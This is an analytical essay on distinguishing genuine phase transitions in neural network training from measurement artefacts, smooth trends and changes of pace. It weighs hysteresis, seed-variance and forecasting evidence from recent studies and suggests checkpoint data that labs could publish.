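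Some lag is normal in any system that learns, because its current state depends on its earlier ones. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) offers a way to distinguish this ordinary lag from the delay of a network trapped in a metastable state. From a random start, a network of 170 parameters reached the better of two solutions in about 10 epochs. From a state produced by stronger weight decay, it stayed stuck for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly. The waiting time grew exponentially as the learning rate fell. Halving the learning rate would roughly double an ordinary delay but would lengthen a metastable one far more.

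Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, tried a simpler test on Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The control parameter, β, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards answers that people prefer. After 200 steps at β = 0.01, five runs averaged +0.29 on a continuous measure of logic. Runs that spent 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 averaged −0.12. But these runs trained for twice as long, and there was no comparison group that spent all 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training could explain the lower score. The logic measure has only three questions, and two other 7-billion-parameter models showed no such sharp change as β varied.

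Scatter between seeds is easier to measure than hysteresis but also easier to misread. It peaks at any steep rise, because small differences in progress there make large differences in score. The test is whether the peak variance multiplied by system size grows as the system gets larger. This product keeps growing at a transition of either kind, but stays constant if the parts of the system don't affect one another, because variance is then inversely proportional to size.

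### What each explanation predicts

An asterisk marks a result that fits more than one explanation.

| Test | Measurement artefact | Smooth trend | Change of pace | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore two models' answers continuously | Most of the gap disappears | Gap remains* | Gap remains* | Gap usually remains* |
| Vary one input in small steps, with a continuous score | Gradual rise* | Gradual rise* | Gradual rise* | Jump or corner, rounded in small systems |
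| Measure the width as the system grows | Settles* | Settles* | Settles* | Shrinks as a power of size |
| Measure variance × size at its peak | Levels off* | Levels off* | Levels off* | Keeps growing |
| Compare seeds | One peak* | One peak, or two if success needs luck* | One peak, or two if success needs luck* | Two peaks if first-order*, one if continuous* |
| Change the training mix and change it back | No lasting lag* | Ordinary lag* | Ordinary lag* | Very long lag if first-order, ordinary lag if continuous* |
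| Forecast from smaller or older models | Works with a continuous score* | Often works* | Fails if the forecaster doesn't know about the new input* | Can work or fail* |

The tests of width and scatter best distinguish a phase transition from the alternatives, but both require several system sizes. Comparing seeds takes less compute, but the result doesn't clearly support or rule out any of the explanations.

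### Why a successful forecast doesn't settle the question

The record of forecasting gives little support for treating a surprising jump as evidence of a phase transition or a predictable one as evidence of a trend, though people often do both.

An early method relied on fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, noticed that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moves the starting point to still weaker models. The team described this with the formula

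E = k × (ln D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

One study used checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that was still at or near chance to predict where larger models would start to improve on four benchmarks. All four forecasts were correct to within 0.1 nats. The method worked when the first model above chance had used 1.9 to 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the fit, depending on the benchmark.

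An error of 0.1 nats means almost a threefold error in model size, at the rate implied by another forecast from Snell and colleagues. They predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems, at about 325 billion parameters. They put that 0.15 nats beyond the largest existing version, which had 70 billion. Nobody could check the forecast because Meta never built a LLaMA 2 model that large. Snell and colleagues also assume that their curve has a corner at E, so predicting its position correctly doesn't show that the real curve has a corner.

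In a larger study from February 2026, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested how long such relations last. They collected scores for thousands of open-weight models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve against the logarithm of pretraining compute so that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should score below it. They then checked each curve against models from the following months. On four benchmarks, the share below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the curve.

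The stability is real but easy to overrate, because even a flat line that didn't depend on compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The curve also pools models with many different training recipes, which could obscure any threshold within a single recipe.

The mathematics result shows how an unpredicted improvement can still be smooth. In a related fit, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. The older relation between compute and scores did not predict this rise. Better data and post-training could have produced all of it in small steps, which a forecast based on compute alone would have missed.

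A predictable change can also be sharp. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve steadily above 30%. At 20%, it still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. The threshold also appeared in the loss, so the scoring rule didn't create it.

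The team explains the threshold by limited capacity, as in the simple network described earlier, which had room for only its most valuable features. The critical share falls as a power of model size, so measurements from a few models can be used to estimate it for a larger one. But the scores alone of models below the threshold would show almost no progress to extrapolate.

Most of these experiments concern memory, although Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold when models learned to calculate the slope of a line. It is still unclear whether the threshold is a phase transition in the strict sense. A model with 410 million parameters went from near zero at a share of 30% to 80% at a share of 40%, which looks sharper than the smaller model's rise. However, it had four times as many biographies to learn, and the team tested it only at intervals of ten percentage points.

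The timing of an abrupt change can also be forecast within a single run. Howe found that induction typically appeared at about 1.19 times the training step of the warning sign. In a final test with a new learning rate, induction appeared within the range published in advance in all five runs, and it still arrived abruptly. A forecast therefore helps to decide between a transition and a trend only when the two imply different numbers, as they do for the width at 640 million parameters in the invented example.

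### What outsiders can test and what laboratories should publish

Outsiders can use public scores alone to look for artefacts and changes of pace. They can reduce the cost by choosing which models to test, as Zhang and colleagues did to recover nearly the same curves for about 20% of the testing cost. The same team looked for leaked questions by checking whether models released after a 2025 mathematics contest did better on it than their scores on an older test implied. The models did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference. These methods can't reveal a phase transition, because public scores seldom include more than one training run of the same size and recipe.

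Researchers can test more with open models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Anyone can use the roughly 7,000 new checkpoints to look for two-peaked results, or to measure whether a change takes up a smaller share of training in larger models. But nobody can measure the width of a jump that fits entirely between two public checkpoints. When Howe tested five of the original Pythia models, all lacked induction at 1.07 billion tokens and had it at the next stage, about 2.1 billion.

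Only the lab developing a frontier model can vary its training data, train control models or test for hysteresis at that scale. Even that lab usually trains its largest model once, but it can continue training from one checkpoint several times, with different seeds and data. It can also run the full experiment on smaller models and test the resulting prediction on the large one.

The most useful disclosure would be scores from closely spaced checkpoints on the task where the developer reports a jump. These should be log-probabilities or success rates over many attempts, and they should cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The previous model's results on the same problems, with the same tools and budget, would show how large the gap was. Results from repeated runs of smaller models would show how much of that gap could be due to chance. Together, these results would give outsiders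 better evidence of whether the jump was abrupt than the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, and a company could share them without releasing a model's weights or training data.
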